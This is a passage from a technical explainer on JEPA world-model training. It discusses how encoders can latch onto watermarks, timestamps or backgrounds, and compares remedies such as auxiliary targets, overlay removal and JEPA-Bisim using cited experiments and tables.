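Some overlays could also defeat the method. Drone footage sometimes shows the control stick positions on screen, and an encoder could extract the action from that display and ignore the drone's surroundings. Subtracting latents would not help, because the display changes with the action.

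### Adding another target

Instead of recorded actions, an added network can learn to compute another chosen value $p(x)$, such as a reward, from the latent of each image $x$. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a JEPA trained with such a network must give two images different latents if $p$ differs between them now or would differ after the same sequence of actions. The proof assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation, and that training brings both the prediction error and the added network's error to zero.

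The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two such images had the same latent. Given the same sequence of actions, the predictor would produce the same latent for both at every step. The added network would then compute the same $p$ for both at the end, although the true values differ.

In the accompanying experiment, each image shows between zero and eight objects, and an action adds or removes one. The value $p$ indicates only whether there are exactly four. It is "no" for both two and three objects, but adding one object changes it to "yes" only in the image with three, so the encoder has to distinguish the two images. The same reasoning applies to every pair of counts, so the latent must separate nine cases even though $p$ has only two values.

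The trained latents formed nine clusters. Training on $p$ alone produced only three rough groups, and training on prediction alone collapsed them all into one.

The objects' shape and colour stay constant throughout an episode, as a fixed pattern would, and a decoder could not recover either from the latent. This is encouraging, but the model has no anti-collapse term, so the encoder was not rewarded for using shape or colour to spread out the latents. Yu and colleagues also point out that their guarantee protects the distinctions that $p$ requires but does not force the encoder to drop any others. In a JEPA with SIGReg, a watermark could still take up whatever part of the latent the extra target leaves free.

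The choice of $p$ therefore matters a lot. When Yu and colleagues used 256 random weighted sums as the target, the decoder recovered the objects' positions and some of their shape and colour. But a watermark changes such sums too, so by the theorem the encoder would have to keep the watermark. A reward that depends on the ball is a much better choice, if someone can supply it.

### Targeting one image and changing another

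Adding a target can also affect features outside that target. Levy and colleagues tested this with their collages of four photographs, in which A and B help predict each other, as do C and D. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a coarse version of C from the latent. At the highest weight, a probe could recognise D almost as accurately as C, although D was never a target. A and B became harder to recognise.

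Their formula predicts this. Once the latent has to contain C, also recording D lowers the prediction error, because each photograph often reappears in the other's place. Recording A and B doesn't lower the error, so they drop out of the latent. But the evidence is limited, because each setting had only one training run and the effect did not always grow with the weight.

In the second experiment, Levy and colleagues gave C directly to the predictor through a separate small encoder, so the main latent did not have to contain it. When C was often copied to D's position, D became easier to recognise from the main latent. The predictor could now use its own copy of C to predict the next D. When copying was least frequent, D became harder to recognise. At the highest copying rate, the main latent contained less information about C.

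For a scene with an overlay, the first method is more direct. For example, requiring the latent to encode the ball's speed should also favour encoding the ball's position, which the speed helps to predict. Giving the speed to the predictor might have the same effect. Giving the predictor a copy of the watermark probably would not remove the watermark from the latent, because the watermark is already fully predictable and, by the formula, would remain so.

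### Removing or varying the overlay

Someone who knows what the overlay looks like can change the images instead. Cropping removes a timestamp at the edge of the frame, and a black box can cover one elsewhere. Like a logo that never changes, the box offers no shortcut if it is identical in all clips, but it becomes one if its position or shade differs from clip to clip. Neither method works for a watermark that covers the whole frame.

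The alternative is to resample the overlay so that it varies from frame to frame. The dot and pendulum experiments suggest that this would work, since the encoders handled resampled noise well. Adding general noise to the image is a poor substitute. For the earlier watermark of one grey level, with camera noise of ten, adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 50 to every pixel reduces the watermark's signal-to-noise ratio from 22.4 to 4.4. Its correlation between frames is still 0.95, as high as the ball's, and the image is now very grainy.

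If the exact watermark is known, a far smaller change is enough. Adding a random multiple of it to each frame, with a standard deviation of three grey levels, reduces the correlation to 0.1. The adversarial lens searches for such features automatically, but it cannot distinguish a watermark from useful content.

The variation also has to occur within each clip. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) tested randomised backgrounds on a task of steering a ball through a maze. They used DINO-WM, which trains a predictor on the latents of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. They altered the background in 40% of the training data but kept it constant within each clip, so that the changes would not make the ball's movement harder to learn. This is sensible with a frozen encoder, but it would give an encoder trained from scratch the same kind of fixed pattern that made the JEPAs fail in the dot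 experiment.

The table shows how much planning success fell when the background changed at test time, relative to each model's success on the original background. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Test background | DINO-WM | With randomised backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slight change | 10.0% | 0.0% | −2.6% |
| Colour gradient | 25.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Large colour change | 30.0% | 17.1% | −10.3% |
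| Large colour gradient | 40.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Moving dots | 2.5% | 0.0% | −5.1% |

Each result comes from 50 attempts, so a single attempt changes it by about 2.5 points and the small differences mean little. The large differences show why randomisation requires knowing in advance which changes to cover. It protected the model completely against the two milder background changes, but success fell by 22.0% on a strong gradient that the training variations did not cover.

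### Matching latents by what happens next

JEPA-Bisim doesn't need a list of possible backgrounds. It trains a small extra encoder on the frozen latents so that images with similar futures end up close together. For two of its latents $w$ and $w'$, with actions $a$ and $a'$ and predictor $T$, the added loss is

$$\big(\lVert w-w'\rVert - \gamma\,\lVert T(w,a)-T(w',a')\rVert\big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is below 1. Suppose two latents differ only in the background, by a distance $D$, and the predictor preserves that difference. The loss asks for a distance of $\gamma D$, so training pulls them together.

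But this term treats two balls that are $D$ apart and move in parallel the same way, so it cannot separate background from position on its own. A modified anti-collapse term largely makes that distinction. VICReg requires every number in the latent to vary. Toso and colleagues instead require variation in every main direction except the strongest, because the strongest direction in their maze images mostly reflected the background. With ordinary VICReg, the latents were still separated by background after 50 epochs, and they matched up better with the modified term.

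This works for a conspicuous background, but a faint watermark is unlikely to be the strongest direction in a frozen encoder's latents, so the method might leave it in place. The method also relies on good frozen latents. When Toso and colleagues trained the visual encoder from scratch, success fell by an average of 29.4% over the five test backgrounds, compared with 21.5% for DINO-WM.

### What each remedy has to know

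All of these methods use information that the unlabelled frames do not contain. None of the experiments included a clock, so the entries for clocks below are deduced from the training objectives.

| Remedy | What someone has to know | Running clock | Content most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives from the same clip | That the useful content changes within a clip | Can become a stronger shortcut | Walls, identities and other constants |
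| Action prediction | The action at every step | Can stay in the latent | Things the agent doesn't affect |
| Extra target | A value that depends on the useful content | Can stay in the latent | Anything the value doesn't depend on |
| Removing or varying the overlay | The overlay's appearance and position | Disappears if fully covered | Parts of the scene under the cover |
| JEPA-Bisim | Which direction of the latent holds the background | Depends on that direction | Useful content along that direction |

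Negatives from the same clip need the least extra data, because any video collection records which frames belong together. Action prediction and extra targets need more data and a decision about what the encoder will be used for, but they can protect the useful content even if nobody has noticed the overlay. Cropping and variation don't require that decision, but they miss any overlay that nobody thought to look for.

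A team with robot recordings could combine several of these methods by cropping out a known timestamp, using the logged commands to keep information about the arm in the latent, and adding the positions of nearby people as a prediction target. It would still need labels for those positions in at least some frames.
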